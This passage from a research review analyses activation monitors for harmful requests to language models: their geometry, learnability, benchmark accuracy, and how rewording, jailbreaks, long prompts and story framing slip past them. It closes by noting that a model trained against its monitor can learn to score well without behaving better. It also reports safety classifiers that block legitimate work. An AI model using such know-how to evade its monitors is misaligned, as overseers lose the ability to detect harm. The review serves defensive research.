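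In high dimensions, a cone only slightly narrower than a half-space can behave very differently from the half-space. Nearly all random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost perpendicular to a given axis, so half are within 90 degrees of it but fewer than one in a trillion trillion are within 80 degrees. Far from the training data, a linear probe therefore flags half of all random directions, while an 80-degree cone flags practically none.

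Training can also change the assumption a designer built into a monitor. When Uehara and colleagues trained 36 cones on all their categories of harm together, 9 widened to 90 degrees and became half-spaces. They also tried 36 cylinders, which flag everything close to the axis and everything beyond two flat ends. Of these, 27 shrank to a radius of zero. That left only the flat ends, with the safe region between them, so a shape meant to enclose harm now relied on the assumption that the safe region is convex.

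### Monitors that take their shape from training

A polynomial probe adds squares, and sometimes higher powers, to a linear probe. A full second-degree polynomial in 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million coefficients, so Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, use a limited number of directions u₁, u₂, ..., uᵣ and compute

s = b + w·h + λ₁(u₁·h)² + λ₂(u₂·h)² + ... + λᵣ(uᵣ·h)².

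If none of the λ's is negative, the score at any point on a straight segment is at most the larger of the scores at its two ends, so the unflagged set is convex. If none is positive, the flagged set is convex. If the signs are mixed, usually neither set is guaranteed to be convex. In the one-number example, h² − 3.36 flags both tails and 2.25 − h² flags the middle, so the same kind of probe can assume that either the unflagged set or the flagged set is convex.

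Comparing two Gaussians, one for harmless activations and one for harmful ones, also gives a polynomial of this kind. If both have the same covariance, the squared terms cancel, leaving a linear probe. If the covariances differ, then in any direction where one Gaussian is wider, the monitor assigns faraway activations to that Gaussian.

For other polynomial probes, too, the highest power determines the output far from the data. The probe usually treats h and −h alike if that power is even, and usually flags only one of them if it is odd. Oldfield and colleagues can also run the probe in stages, starting with the linear part and stopping if that gives a confident answer. Far from the data, the linear score is nearly always extreme, so the probe stops after the linear part and gives the same answer as a linear probe.

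A small neural network with one hidden layer computes

s = b + v·ReLU(Eh + e),

which is a linear probe on the output of an encoder. If no entry of v is negative, the unflagged set is convex, and if none is positive, the flagged set is. Training normally produces both signs, and the flagged set can then have dents, holes or separate pieces.

The ReLUs divide activation space into polytopes, and the score is affine within each one. A ray from the origin eventually enters a polytope and stays there, so the score changes at a constant rate from then on. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) uses this to prove that, under a mild condition, a ReLU classifier's confidence approaches 100% along almost every such ray. A neural network monitor can therefore be most confident where it had no training data, and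 so can a linear probe.

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) found in experiments that the outputs of ReLU networks became linear soon after the inputs left the range of the training data. Many newer networks replace ReLU with a smooth function called GELU. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) measured a GELU network and found that its output kept growing on both sides, even though GELU itself flattens out on one side.

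Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit. It wouldn't apply directly if a monitor first rescaled every activation to the same length. They also describe an alternative, a network that adds up terms that fade with distance from stored training points. Far from all of those points, it gives every class nearly the same probability. With two classes, harmful and harmless, each gets about 50%, so whether the monitor flags the activation depends on its cut-off.

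### Does convexity make a concept easier to learn?

When nothing is known about how the data are distributed, the number of examples needed to learn a shape depends mainly on the *VC dimension* of the class of shapes it belongs to. This is the largest number of points that shapes in the class can divide in every possible way. For half-spaces in d dimensions, it is d + 1. Hyperplanes can divide d + 1 suitably placed points in every way, but Radon's theorem implies that they cannot do so for any set of d + 2 points. In the plane, for example, no line separates one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair.

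The VC dimension of convex sets is infinite, because a convex polygon can pick out any subset of a finite set of points on a circle. So without an assumption about the data, no number of examples is guaranteed to be enough to learn a concept, even if the concept is known to be convex.

Limiting the number of faces a polytope can have limits the VC dimension. In d dimensions, polytopes with at most k faces have a VC dimension of order dk log k, as Kupavskii (2020) explains in *The VC-dimension of k-vertex d-polytopes*. *Optimal Bounds on the VC-dimension* (Csikós, Mustafa and Kupavskii, 2018) had shown that this bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor. Unions of k half-spaces have the same VC dimension, because they are the complements of such polytopes. By this measure, a monitor that flags an activation when any of k probes fires (a union) is as hard to learn as one that flags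 it only when all of them fire (a polytope).

Convex sets are learnable if the data follow a Gaussian distribution, but learning them can still take many examples. In *Learning Geometric Concepts via Gaussian Surface Area*, Klivans, O'Donnell and Servedio (2008) proved that learning an arbitrary convex set in d dimensions to a fixed accuracy under this assumption takes at least 2^(c√d) examples, for some positive constant c. This holds even if the learning algorithm can also request labels for points it chooses. Quadrupling the number of dimensions squares the bound.

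The time needed to learn a shape depends on how much of the data lies close to its boundary. For a half-space, a ball or a cone with its tip at the origin, that amount stays below a fixed limit regardless of the number of dimensions, d, but for an arbitrary convex set it can grow with d. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) lists the learning times for several shapes, and the 2008 bound for convex sets still stands. A simple non-convex region can be easier to learn than a complicated convex one. For example, a region built from a handful of balls need not be convex, but for a given accuracy the time to learn it grows only as a fixed power of d, though that power can be large.

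Learning is harder still for a monitor that sees only harmless examples. Goyal and Rademacher (2009) proved in *Learning convex bodies is hard* that learning a convex region from random points inside it can take at least 2^(c√(d/ε)) points, where d is the number of dimensions, ε is the error allowed and c is a constant. Their proof starts with the d-dimensional version of an octahedron, which has 2^d faces, and puts a shallow pyramid on some of them. Every choice of faces gives a convex shape. In 20 dimensions, there are more than a million faces, and a random point reveals at most whether one of them has a pyramid. The proof then combines several such shapes so that mistakes about the pyramids add up to a large error.

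Even half-spaces, which are easy to learn from harmful and harmless examples together, can be impossible to learn from only one kind. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (2026) notes that this is true even in two dimensions. Suppose inputs lie on a circle. Half of them are harmful and sit at a single point, which a line can separate from the rest, while the harmless ones are spread over the other points. Someone who sees only harmless examples can't tell the harmful point from the many harmless points missing from the sample. Flagging every unseen point would cause false alarms, and accepting them all would let the harmful inputs through.

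*Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) gives the general condition for learning a class of shapes from members alone. If the learner may answer with any shape, the class is learnable exactly when the collection of all overlaps of finitely many of its shapes has finite VC dimension. Half-spaces fail this condition because their overlaps include every polytope, while boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet it because the overlap of two boxes is another box. A Gaussian monitor avoids the problem by assuming that harmless activations form a bell-shaped cloud, and its guarantees depend on how accurate that assumption is.

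## Do monitors with better-fitting shapes detect more?

When test data resemble the training data, replacing a simple boundary with a cone, a polynomial or a boundary with several faces usually improves detection by about two percentage points or less. Many of the experiments also changed something else, such as the training method, so even these small gains may not come from a better fit.

### Polytopes and neural networks

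Chen and colleagues compared their polytope with a neural network that had the same number of parameters. They gave three models prompts from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and recorded the models' activations as they answered. If an answer was unsafe, they labelled every token in it as unsafe. They trained on 80% of the prompts and tested on the other 20%, which came from the same three collections. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

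| Monitor | Llama2-7B | Ministral-8B | Qwen2-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polytope | 91.2 | 90.8 | 84.0 |
| Neural network of equal size | 97.3 | 92.9 | 87.6 |
| Neural network with five more layers | 91.1 | 90.7 | 86.1 |

The network of equal size beat the polytope on every model, by 2.1 to 6.0 points. The network with five more layers did worse, and its accuracy on Llama varied far more between training runs, so flexibility alone doesn't explain the gap. Part of it may come from the monitors' different training objectives. The polytope also uses a ReLU encoder, which makes the two monitors more alike than their names suggest. Chen and colleagues built the polytope mainly to steer models away from unsafe answers, and it did that better than the network.

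### How many faces does a monitor need?

If each kind of harm lies beyond a different face, a polytope with more faces should detect more. Chen and colleagues tested this on BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers with human labels for 14 categories of harm. They trained a separate polytope for each category, using the activation at the end of each answer, and varied the number of faces from 1 to 60. The test accuracies, averaged over the categories, were as follows.

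| Faces | Llama2-7B | Ministral-8B | Qwen2-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.1 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| 10 | 88.2 | 84.8 | 83.9 |
| 20 | 87.1 | 83.8 | 84.0 |
| 30 | 86.9 | 83.4 | 84.5 |
| 40 | 87.2 | 83.6 | 83.9 |
| 50 | 86.1 | 83.2 | 84.9 |
| 60 | 85.5 | 83.1 | 83.3 |

These averages jump from 1 to 10 faces and change little after that, whereas the paper describes steady improvement up to about 30. Most of the jump comes from two categories. On misinformation, monitors with one face scored 50 to 56%. On animal abuse, they scored 60% for Llama and exactly 50% in every run for Ministral, the score a monitor would get on balanced data by giving every example the same label. Training had probably failed in these cases, since a monitor with one face scored 93.5% on animal abuse for Qwen, the best result for any number of faces. Without these two categories, monitors with one face average 87.9% on Ministral,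 and those with more faces average at most 86.0%.

Small differences in these results deserve little weight. Several scores and their standard deviations are identical for Llama and Ministral, which is unlikely for two different models and may be a copying error.

The case for several faces is strongest when one monitor has to cover every kind of harm. Chen and colleagues also trained monitors on all 14 categories together. On the three models, one face scored 81.2%, 80.2% and 79.5%, the polytope scored 82.2%, 82.2% and 80.3%, and a neural network of similar size scored 83.9%, 83.9% and 83.1%. Compared with one face, the extra faces added 0.8 to 2.0 points and the network added 2.7 to 3.7.

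A polytope with one face looks like the linear case, but the encoder makes it a small neural network whose boundary can curve in activation space. These experiments therefore don't show how much a polytope improves on an ordinary linear probe.

Uehara and colleagues report that far fewer faces are enough. They replaced the encoder with a sparse autoencoder and trained a separate monitor for each BeaverTails category on Qwen3.5-9B. Two planes worked best for 12 of the 14 categories, one of which had no results. They give an accuracy of 96 to 99% for these monitors, but the figures in their table range from 94.9% for misinformation to 99.0% for drugs and weapons. On the base model, which has not been trained as an assistant, accuracy ranged from 80.6 to 98.7%.

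However, the method could not have returned a single plane. Uehara and colleagues grouped the harmful activations into clusters and used one plane for each cluster. They chose the number of clusters with the silhouette score, which needs at least two clusters because it compares an activation's distance from the rest of its own cluster with its distance from the nearest other cluster. A separate search that started from random planes also tried no fewer than two, and the paper reports no result for one. Its finding therefore doesn't rule out that a single plane would do just as well.

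"Best" also refers to the clustering, not to accuracy. On the smaller Qwen2-1.5B, the same procedure chose two planes for ten categories, and in seven of these the random search found a more accurate monitor with more planes. On child abuse, for example, two planes scored 83.3% and five scored 93.1%. Over all 14 categories, the random search averaged 88.4% and the clustering method 86.8%, but this comparison favors the random search because its figure is the best of many settings.

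### Cones instead of flat faces

Uehara and colleagues also replaced the flat faces with cones. A cone should fit better if harmful activations lie in similar directions from its tip. They used a separate monitor for each category of harm on Qwen3.5-9B. Of the 12 categories with results for both shapes, cones were more accurate in five, flat faces were more accurate in five, and two were tied. Cones were 0.1 percentage points more accurate on average, mostly because of the child abuse category, where they scored 97.4% and flat faces scored 95.7%.

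Cones did better than flat faces when one monitor covered all 14 categories. With 36 constraints each, cones scored 95.6% on 29,414 test examples and flat faces scored 94.0%. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may not be due to shape either. The training code rescaled the axis of every cone to length 1 but left the vectors that define the flat faces at their original lengths, which ranged from 4.9 to 17.3. Uehara and colleagues attribute the flat faces' lower score to this difference in scaling.

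The result for cylinders supports that explanation. This monitor was mostly flat after training, so curvature contributed very little to its score of 95.0%, which was one point higher than the polytope's. The code had rescaled its vectors too. Testing a polytope with rescaled vectors would show how much of the remaining 0.6 points comes from the cones' shape.

The polytope missed fewer harmful examples than the cylinders (5.2% versus 8.3%) but flagged more harmless ones (6.8% versus 1.7%). Accuracy at each monitor's own threshold doesn't show which would catch more harmful examples at the false alarm rate a company can tolerate. The company would need to set both monitors to that rate before comparing them.

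Uehara and colleagues also predicted that cones would help most in categories whose harmful activations point in similar directions. On the base model, the correlation between how concentrated the directions were and the cones' advantage was 0.57 across 13 categories. On the assistant version, it was 0.24 across 12 categories, which could easily be chance. The angles the cones learned are similarly mixed evidence. Child abuse and self-harm both had narrow cones of about 50 degrees, but the cones helped only in the child abuse category.

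A monitor's training can matter far more than its shape. The worst cone from a two-stage training schedule scored 53.5% on drug abuse, while the best cones from a three-stage schedule scored at least 93% in every category.

### Inner and outer rings

A cone with its tip at the origin classifies an activation only by its direction. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) tests a monitor that also uses only direction but learns from harmless prompts alone. The monitor finds the direction along which last-token activations vary most across 200 prompts from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. It then measures the angle between this direction and each new activation, and flags angles that are unusually large or small for a harmless prompt.

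The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions. Below are the average angles for the assistant versions of two small models, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Model | Alpaca prompts | AdvBench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 67° (15°) | 103° (2°) |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 101° (10°) | 75° (2°) |

On a chart that shows the angle as distance from the centre, the harmful prompts form a narrow outer ring for Qwen3.5 and a narrow inner ring for Qwen2.5. Llorente-Saguer concluded that people designing a monitor can't assume in advance whether harmful prompts will have larger or smaller angles than other prompts.

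The reversal may simply come from an arbitrary choice of sign. The direction of greatest variation can be written as v or −v, since both describe the same line. Using −v turns an angle θ into 180° − θ, so Qwen3.5's angles of 67° and 103° become 113° and 77°. The harmful prompts then form the inner ring, as they do for Qwen2.5. Unless something other than software convention fixes the sign, the two families may not differ in this respect.

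Across six versions of the two models, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.96. AUROC is the probability that a monitor gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Llorente-Saguer suspected the harmful ring was so narrow because AdvBench prompts are similar in form. The follow-up study, *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026), found that every AdvBench prompt ends with a full stop and almost no Alpaca prompt does. Final punctuation alone gives an AUROC above 0.99, better than the ring monitor. The first study doesn't mention removing the punctuation, and its monitor read only the last token, so the monitor may have been detecting full stops.

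In the follow-up, Llorente-Saguer removed final punctuation and tested 12 models of 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters from four families. Monitors trained only on harmless prompts now had AUROCs below 0.78 on every model. Llorente-Saguer also summarised prompts differently, taking the highest value of each coordinate over all the tokens, so removing punctuation may not account for the whole drop.

Monitors trained on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts did much better. The table gives averages over the 12 models, on a test set that also included prompts from other datasets.

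| Monitor | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught at a 1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between class averages | 0.975 | 71% |
| Trained direction | 0.982 | 80% |
| Trained angle | 0.962 | 61% |

Comparing the trained direction with the trained angle is unusually fair, because both use a single vector w learned with the same training objective. The direction uses the score w·h, so its boundary is flat. The angle depends only on w·h/|h|, so its boundary is a cone around w. The flat boundary caught 19 percentage points more of the harmful prompts at the 1% false alarm rate, even though the AUROCs differ by only 0.02. Monitors with similar AUROCs can therefore perform very differently at the false alarm rates that companies need.

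But Llorente-Saguer tested both monitors at the layer where the difference between class averages had worked best, which favours a flat boundary. The better shape depends on the layer, even within one model. In all three versions of Qwen2.5, the trained direction's AUROC fell below 0.80 across layers 2 to 20, while the trained angle's stayed above 0.95. Activations in those layers may vary in length for reasons unrelated to harm, which would change w·h but not the angle.

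### Separate probes for 55 kinds of harm

One could train a linear probe for each kind of harm instead of choosing a more elaborate shape. Shah, Angeline and colleagues did this for 55 kinds of harm, including employment scams, weapons and racial hatred, in *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025). Their probes used the outputs of attention modules in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and averaged about 90% accuracy.

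The researchers then tested whether each kind of harm has only one direction. They removed each probe's direction w from the activations, replacing h with

h − (w·h / w·w) w,

and trained a new probe on what was left. Average accuracy fell only to about 87%. Shah and colleagues took this as a sign that each kind of harm may have a more complicated, nonlinear representation.

However, a second good probe can exist even if harm has only one direction. Suppose harmful activations average (4, 0) and harmless ones average (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The best probe uses the first coordinate and is right 98% of the time. A probe trained on too few examples might point along (1, 1) instead, 45 degrees away. Along that direction, the averages are 2.83 apart, so the probe is right 92% of the time. If we remove the (1, 1) direction from the activations, the remaining difference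 between the averages is (2, −2), which also has a length of 2.83, so a new probe can also be right 92% of the time.

The probes in this study probably pointed away from the best direction, because the researchers had only ten prompts for each kind of harm and ten harmless prompts from Alpaca. They used every token of each prompt, but tokens from the same prompt are far from independent. They used 80% of the data for training and 10% for testing. If they split the data by prompt, each probe would be tested on only one harmful and one harmless prompt. If they split it by token, parts of the same prompt would be in both the training and test sets.

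Llorente-Saguer ran a similar test in the follow-up and got the opposite result. The test removed the difference between the class averages from the activations of four assistant models, and a retrained probe then had an average AUROC of only 0.60. Most of this drop was to be expected, because once the two classes have the same average, every linear score also has the same average for both, which leaves a new probe little linear signal to use. What remains depends heavily on which direction the researchers remove, so we can't learn much about the shape of harm from either result.

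The 55 probes don't provide much evidence that different harms need different probes. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the squared length of the probes' weight vectors. Clusters of these vectors matched the dataset's broader categories of harm no better than chance. The probes may have learned a general idea of harm or how Alpaca prompts differ from the prompts in the harmful dataset, since the same ten Alpaca prompts served as the harmless examples.

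Even a good direction for harm in general isn't unique. In the same four assistant models, Llorente-Saguer compared a direction trained on the highest value of each coordinate with one based on the last token. The two directions were about 73 degrees apart, though both came from the same prompts in the same format. Each still had an AUROC above 0.9 on the activations used for the other.

### Polynomial probes

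Oldfield and colleagues tested polynomial probes on larger models and far more data. They used WildGuardMix, a dataset of about 87,000 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts, many written to be hard to classify. For each prompt, they averaged the activations over all tokens. The table gives F1 scores on the test set, averaged over five training runs.

| Probe | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 30B | gpt-oss 20B | Llama 3.2 3B |
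|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 88.0 | 85.5 | 86.7 | 83.2 |
| Bilinear (squared terms only) | 88.8 | 84.9 | 87.1 | 84.8 |
| Neural network | 88.5 | 85.5 | 87.9 | 83.8 |
| Fifth-degree polynomial | 88.9 | 85.6 | 88.1 | 84.5 |

The polynomial beat the linear probe on all four models, but only by 0.04 to 1.35 points, although it had about 257 times as many parameters. The paper also reports gains of up to 10% for particular categories of harmful prompt. That is the largest gain among many comparisons, each on only part of a small test set, so some of it is probably luck. The overall differences are uncertain too, because if two probes disagree on 5% of 1,700 prompts, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about half a point.

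The neural network had about as many parameters as the polynomial, so comparing them tests whether the polynomial's gain comes from flexibility alone. The polynomial scored higher on every model, by 0.1 to 0.7 points. But Oldfield and colleagues trained the polynomial in stages, starting from a finished linear probe and adding one power at a time, while the network started from scratch. On Qwen3, the network did slightly worse than the linear probe, which suggests that the starting point matters. The comparison would be fairer if the network also started from the finished linear probe.

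All these differences are small compared with the drop from validation to test data. The researchers set aside a random fifth of the training prompts for validation. On those prompts, the linear probe scored 95 to 98 and the polynomial probe scored 97 to 98. Both scored about 9 to 13 points lower on the test set. The test prompts belong to the same dataset, but they must differ from the training prompts in some way that affects every probe.

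### Distinguishing shape from flexibility

A more flexible monitor can gain accuracy even if its designer was wrong about the concept's shape, because it can bend its boundary to fit the training data. Comparing it with a neural network of equal size is a useful check. If the assumed shape is right, the monitor should match or beat the network, particularly with few training examples, because it doesn't have to learn the shape from data. The polytope failed this check on HarmBench, and the polynomial passed it narrowly.

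A sharper control would fit one ten-faced polytope around the safe activations and another around the harmful ones. Both have the same number of parameters and the same VC dimension, so they are equally flexible by that measure, but the first assumes that the safe region is convex and the second assumes that the harmful region is. If the first detects clearly more at the same false alarm rate, that is evidence about the shape of these regions. The test would have to leave out the ReLU encoder, which can bend either boundary.

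The equivalent for polynomial probes is to restrict the signs of the squared terms. In the earlier example with phishing and malware on opposite sides of the harmless activations, a quadratic probe that flags both tails catches 88% of the harm. If its squared term can't be positive, it can flag only one interval and catches about 47% at the same false alarm rate. The two probes have the same number of coefficients, so the difference comes entirely from the shape.

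Oldfield and colleagues unintentionally ran half of this experiment. The squared terms in their bilinear probe can only raise the score, so its unflagged set is always convex. The bilinear probe beat the linear probe by 0.5 points on average, and so did the neural network, whose unflagged set could take almost any shape. Requiring a convex safe region therefore loses little accuracy here. The researchers didn't test the reverse, a probe with a convex harmful region, so we can't tell whether it would have done just as well.

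As another control, researchers could replace the real activations with random points from two bell-shaped clouds that have the same averages as the real classes and share one covariance matrix. The best boundary between such clouds is flat, so if a polytope beats a linear probe on them, the gain can't come from a better fit to the shape. Subtracting this gain from the gain on real activations would give a rough estimate of how much the shape contributes.

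None of these studies ran either control. Harmful activations could also form a curved or divided region even if the gain is small. On the weekday circle, a few small extra coordinates let a flat boundary separate any group of days from the rest, and activations in a large model have thousands of coordinates. If a linear probe does as well as a polytope, a company has good reason to use the linear probe, but the result doesn't show that harmful activations fill a half-space.

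## Do the shapes still hold when the inputs change?

If harmful activations fill a convex region, every weighted average of known harmful activations is harmful too. This rarely helps a monitor, because in high dimensions nearly every new activation lies outside the convex hull, the set of all these averages. Suppose each activation is a single number and the known harmful ones are 2 and 4. Convexity implies that 3 is harmful, but it doesn't determine whether 5 is, because the region could end at 4 or continue past 5. A linear probe might flag everything from 2 up, while a monitor that flags everything within 1 of a prototype at 3 would stop at 4. Both flagged sets are convex and fit the data. A known harmless activation at 6 would rule out everything above 6, since 6 would otherwise lie between two harmful points. But in thousands of dimensions, a known harmless activation rarely lies directly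 between a new activation and the known harmful ones.

We therefore can't use convexity to predict how a monitor will perform under a *distribution shift* (a difference between its training inputs and the inputs it receives in use), and have to test the monitor instead.

### Harmless requests about dangerous subjects

Many training sets contrast harmful requests with everyday ones, so a monitor can do well just by recognising dangerous subjects. These sets don't include pairs of requests on the same subject, such as a criminal asking how to deploy a piece of malware and a security analyst asking how it works.

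*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested monitors on 450 pairs of requests, one harmful and one legitimate, on the same topic and with similar wording. Language models drafted the pairs and Schwarz reviewed them by hand. The main test used 70 pairs and five models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The monitor was the difference between class averages that Llorente-Saguer had used, computed from 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts without their final punctuation. Schwarz set each threshold to catch about 95% of AdvBench prompts.

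The monitors had AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on a broad test, but only 0.70 to 0.86 on the matched pairs. In those pairs, they still caught 94 to 100% of the harmful requests, but they also flagged 69 to 99% of the harmless ones. At the same thresholds, they flagged at most 1.2% of the prompts in XSTest, a benchmark of harmless prompts that can sound dangerous. So a low false alarm rate on one difficult benchmark doesn't guarantee a low rate on another.

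The harmful request scored higher than its partner in 83 to 93% of pairs, but a single threshold may still fail to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests in three pairs score 3 and 2, 6 and 5, and 9 and 8. A threshold low enough to catch all three harmful requests also flags two of the harmless ones, because in this example the score depends mostly on the subject and only slightly on what the user wants. When Schwarz chose new thresholds using some of the matched pairs, the average of the two error rates on the other pairs was still 23 to 33%.

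Schwarz had set criteria in advance for calling this pattern an "entanglement wall", including a minimum loss of AUROC and a minimum error after choosing a new threshold. Three of the five monitors met all the criteria, and two gave mixed results. The pairs may not all be well matched, however. An automated judge agreed with 94% of Schwarz's labels for individual requests but found the framing similar in only 72% of pairs.

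### Are monitors better than the model's own refusals?

Monitors matter most when a model answers a request it should have refused. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) compared 38 activation monitors with the refusals of 15 models on 2,248 reworded prompts. Some harmful requests had slang or misspellings, some came with a persuasive argument, and some were jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safety training. The harmless requests had either similar jailbreak wording or an alarming word, as in a request for synonyms "that I can murder in my essay's opening paragraph".

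The median model refused 32% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones. For each model, the researchers set every monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused, then counted the harmful prompts the monitor caught. They also trained classifiers on the text alone, some using word counts and others using sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that a separate small model computes from a sentence). The table gives medians over the 15 models.

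| Detector | What it reads | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | – | 32% |
| Linear probe | Activation at the end of the request | 32% |
| Small neural network | Activation at the end of the request | 36% |
| Word-count classifier | Text | 24% |
| Linear classifier on sentence embeddings | Text | 33% |
| Neural network on sentence embeddings | Text | 35% |
| Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta | Text | 40% |
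| Latent Guard | Activation just before the reply | 44% |

All the activation monitors were nearly perfect on familiar data. Probes applied at the end of the request did about as well on the reworded prompts as the model's refusals and classifiers that don't use activations.

Latent Guard, which compares an activation with the average harmful and harmless activations at every layer, did better when it read the last token before the reply. There, it outperformed the models' own refusals in 12 models and did worse in none. However, it seems to have been reading the model's decision to refuse. Mishra and colleagues tested this by comparing models in pairs, using only prompts that one model refused and the other answered. If a monitor measures only the prompt, it gives the same scores in both models, and their statistic is 0. The statistic is positive when each monitor's scores track its own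 model's refusals. For Latent Guard, it was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply, compared with 0.45 for the model's own probability of opening with a refusal.

On the reworded prompts, every monitor that clearly beat the refusals was tied to them in this way. Such a monitor can detect that a model nearly refused, but it can't catch a request that the model has no tendency to refuse. Some of the monitors' advantage also came from the researchers' method of counting refusals by searching for stock phrases. They audited 135 replies that lacked these phrases, all to harmful prompts, and only 13 gave harmful help.

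The one exception came when the researchers set the threshold using only harmless prompts with alarming words. Linear and neural probes trained on 2,000 examples per class then caught about 50 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than the models refused. Neither Llama Guard 3 nor the neural network on sentence embeddings came close to that gain. But at this threshold, the probes also flagged at least 59% of the harmless prompts with jailbreak wording, while the models refused only 4% of them.

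A monitor that catches only as many harmful prompts as the model refuses could still be worth running. Two detectors that each catch 32% of harmful prompts may catch different ones, and a monitor that doesn't follow the model's decision is more likely to catch prompts the model fails to refuse. But its false alarms would add to the model's mistaken refusals, and comparing totals doesn't show how many harmful prompts the two would catch together.

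### A probe for high-stakes conversations

In other tests, probes still worked well enough to be useful when the inputs changed. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used probes to detect conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as those about medical treatment. They trained the probes on texts that GPT-4o had written and tested them on six other datasets, including medical notes, conversations about mental health and attempts to provoke harmful answers.

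Their main design was an attention probe on layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B. For token activations h₁, h₂, ..., hₙ, it computes

s = α₁(v·h₁) + α₂(v·h₂) + ... + αₙ(v·hₙ),

where the weight αⱼ is proportional to exp(q·hⱼ) and the weights add up to 1. Training sets the vectors q and v. An ordinary linear probe weights all tokens equally, whereas this one can give more weight to the tokens that matter.

The probe's average AUROC on the six datasets was above 0.91, similar to language-model monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and it used about a millionth of the computation. At a 1% false alarm rate, it caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend it as a first filter, where a false alarm only triggers a second check.

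The probe also reacted to individual words. It flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not the same question without "emergency". It could misclassify requests for "responsible money laundering". A request for help harassing people scored lower when it followed a request for a Barcelona itinerary.

Real conversations are probably harder than these datasets, because the researchers dropped the test cases that GPT-4o marked as ambiguous. GPT-4o also labelled both the training and the test data, though people who checked a sample mostly agreed with its labels.

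### Long prompts and the probes in Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on prompts that mix such a request with several code repositories. Similar harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The basic linear probe missed 99% of the requests.

Convexity doesn't help here, because the average activation of such a prompt mixes a few harmful activations with many harmless ones. Suppose 200 harmful tokens score 5 each and 900,000 others score −1 each. The average score is about −0.999, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the harmful tokens. Using the highest score instead would catch the attack, but any harmless token could then cause a false alarm. If each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, about 59% of harmless prompts of this length would raise an alarm.

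The researchers prefer a compromise that passes each activation through a small neural network, computes attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens, and takes the highest average. The table compares this design with others and with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a text monitor. All figures are percentages. The last column is for attacks that another Gemini model rewrote as stories.

| Monitor | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks in stories missed |
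|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 0.5 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 47.6 |
| Attention probe | 0.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.2 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 3.3 | 35.5 |
| Highest ten-token window | 1.2 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.4 | 42.5 |
| Attention probe, using the highest token scores | 44.0 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 8.7 | 20.7 |

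The windowed probe, trained only on shorter prompts, did nearly as well on long prompts as the attention probe trained on long ones. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much. But the windowed probe still missed about a quarter of the attacks that built up over several messages and more than 40% of the attacks in stories. Using the highest token scores caught nearly all the attacks but also flagged 44% of long harmless prompts and 70% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

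Kramár and colleagues also combined the windowed probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which checked only the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain. The combination made fewer errors than either did alone, though the error bars were wide. Google has since put probes based on this work into the public version of Gemini.

### Activation monitors at other companies

Anthropic has also combined probes with text classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes linear probes that were about as robust as small text classifiers on a fixed set of jailbreaks and needed negligible extra compute. The two seemed to pick up different signals, so using both improved detection. During training, the researchers gave more weight to the tokens that mattered most for the label, so the probe could classify the start of a conversation as harmless even if the conversation later became harmful.

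OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company added activation classifiers for cyber abuse with GPT-5.6 and built on those safeguards for Astra. It doesn't describe the classifiers' design or give their error rates, but it warns that the safeguards may slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks that seem unrelated to security. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 says that the model's safety classifiers, which may not all read activations, still block some harmless requests. They cause fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but are more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's. Without false alarm rates on matched requests like Schwarz's, outsiders can't tell how well the monitors in use handle legitimate work on dangerous subjects.

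### Training a model against its monitor

People can also deliberately alter activations to mislead a monitor. Training a model on the monitor's score can have a similar effect, because the model may learn to get better scores without behaving better.

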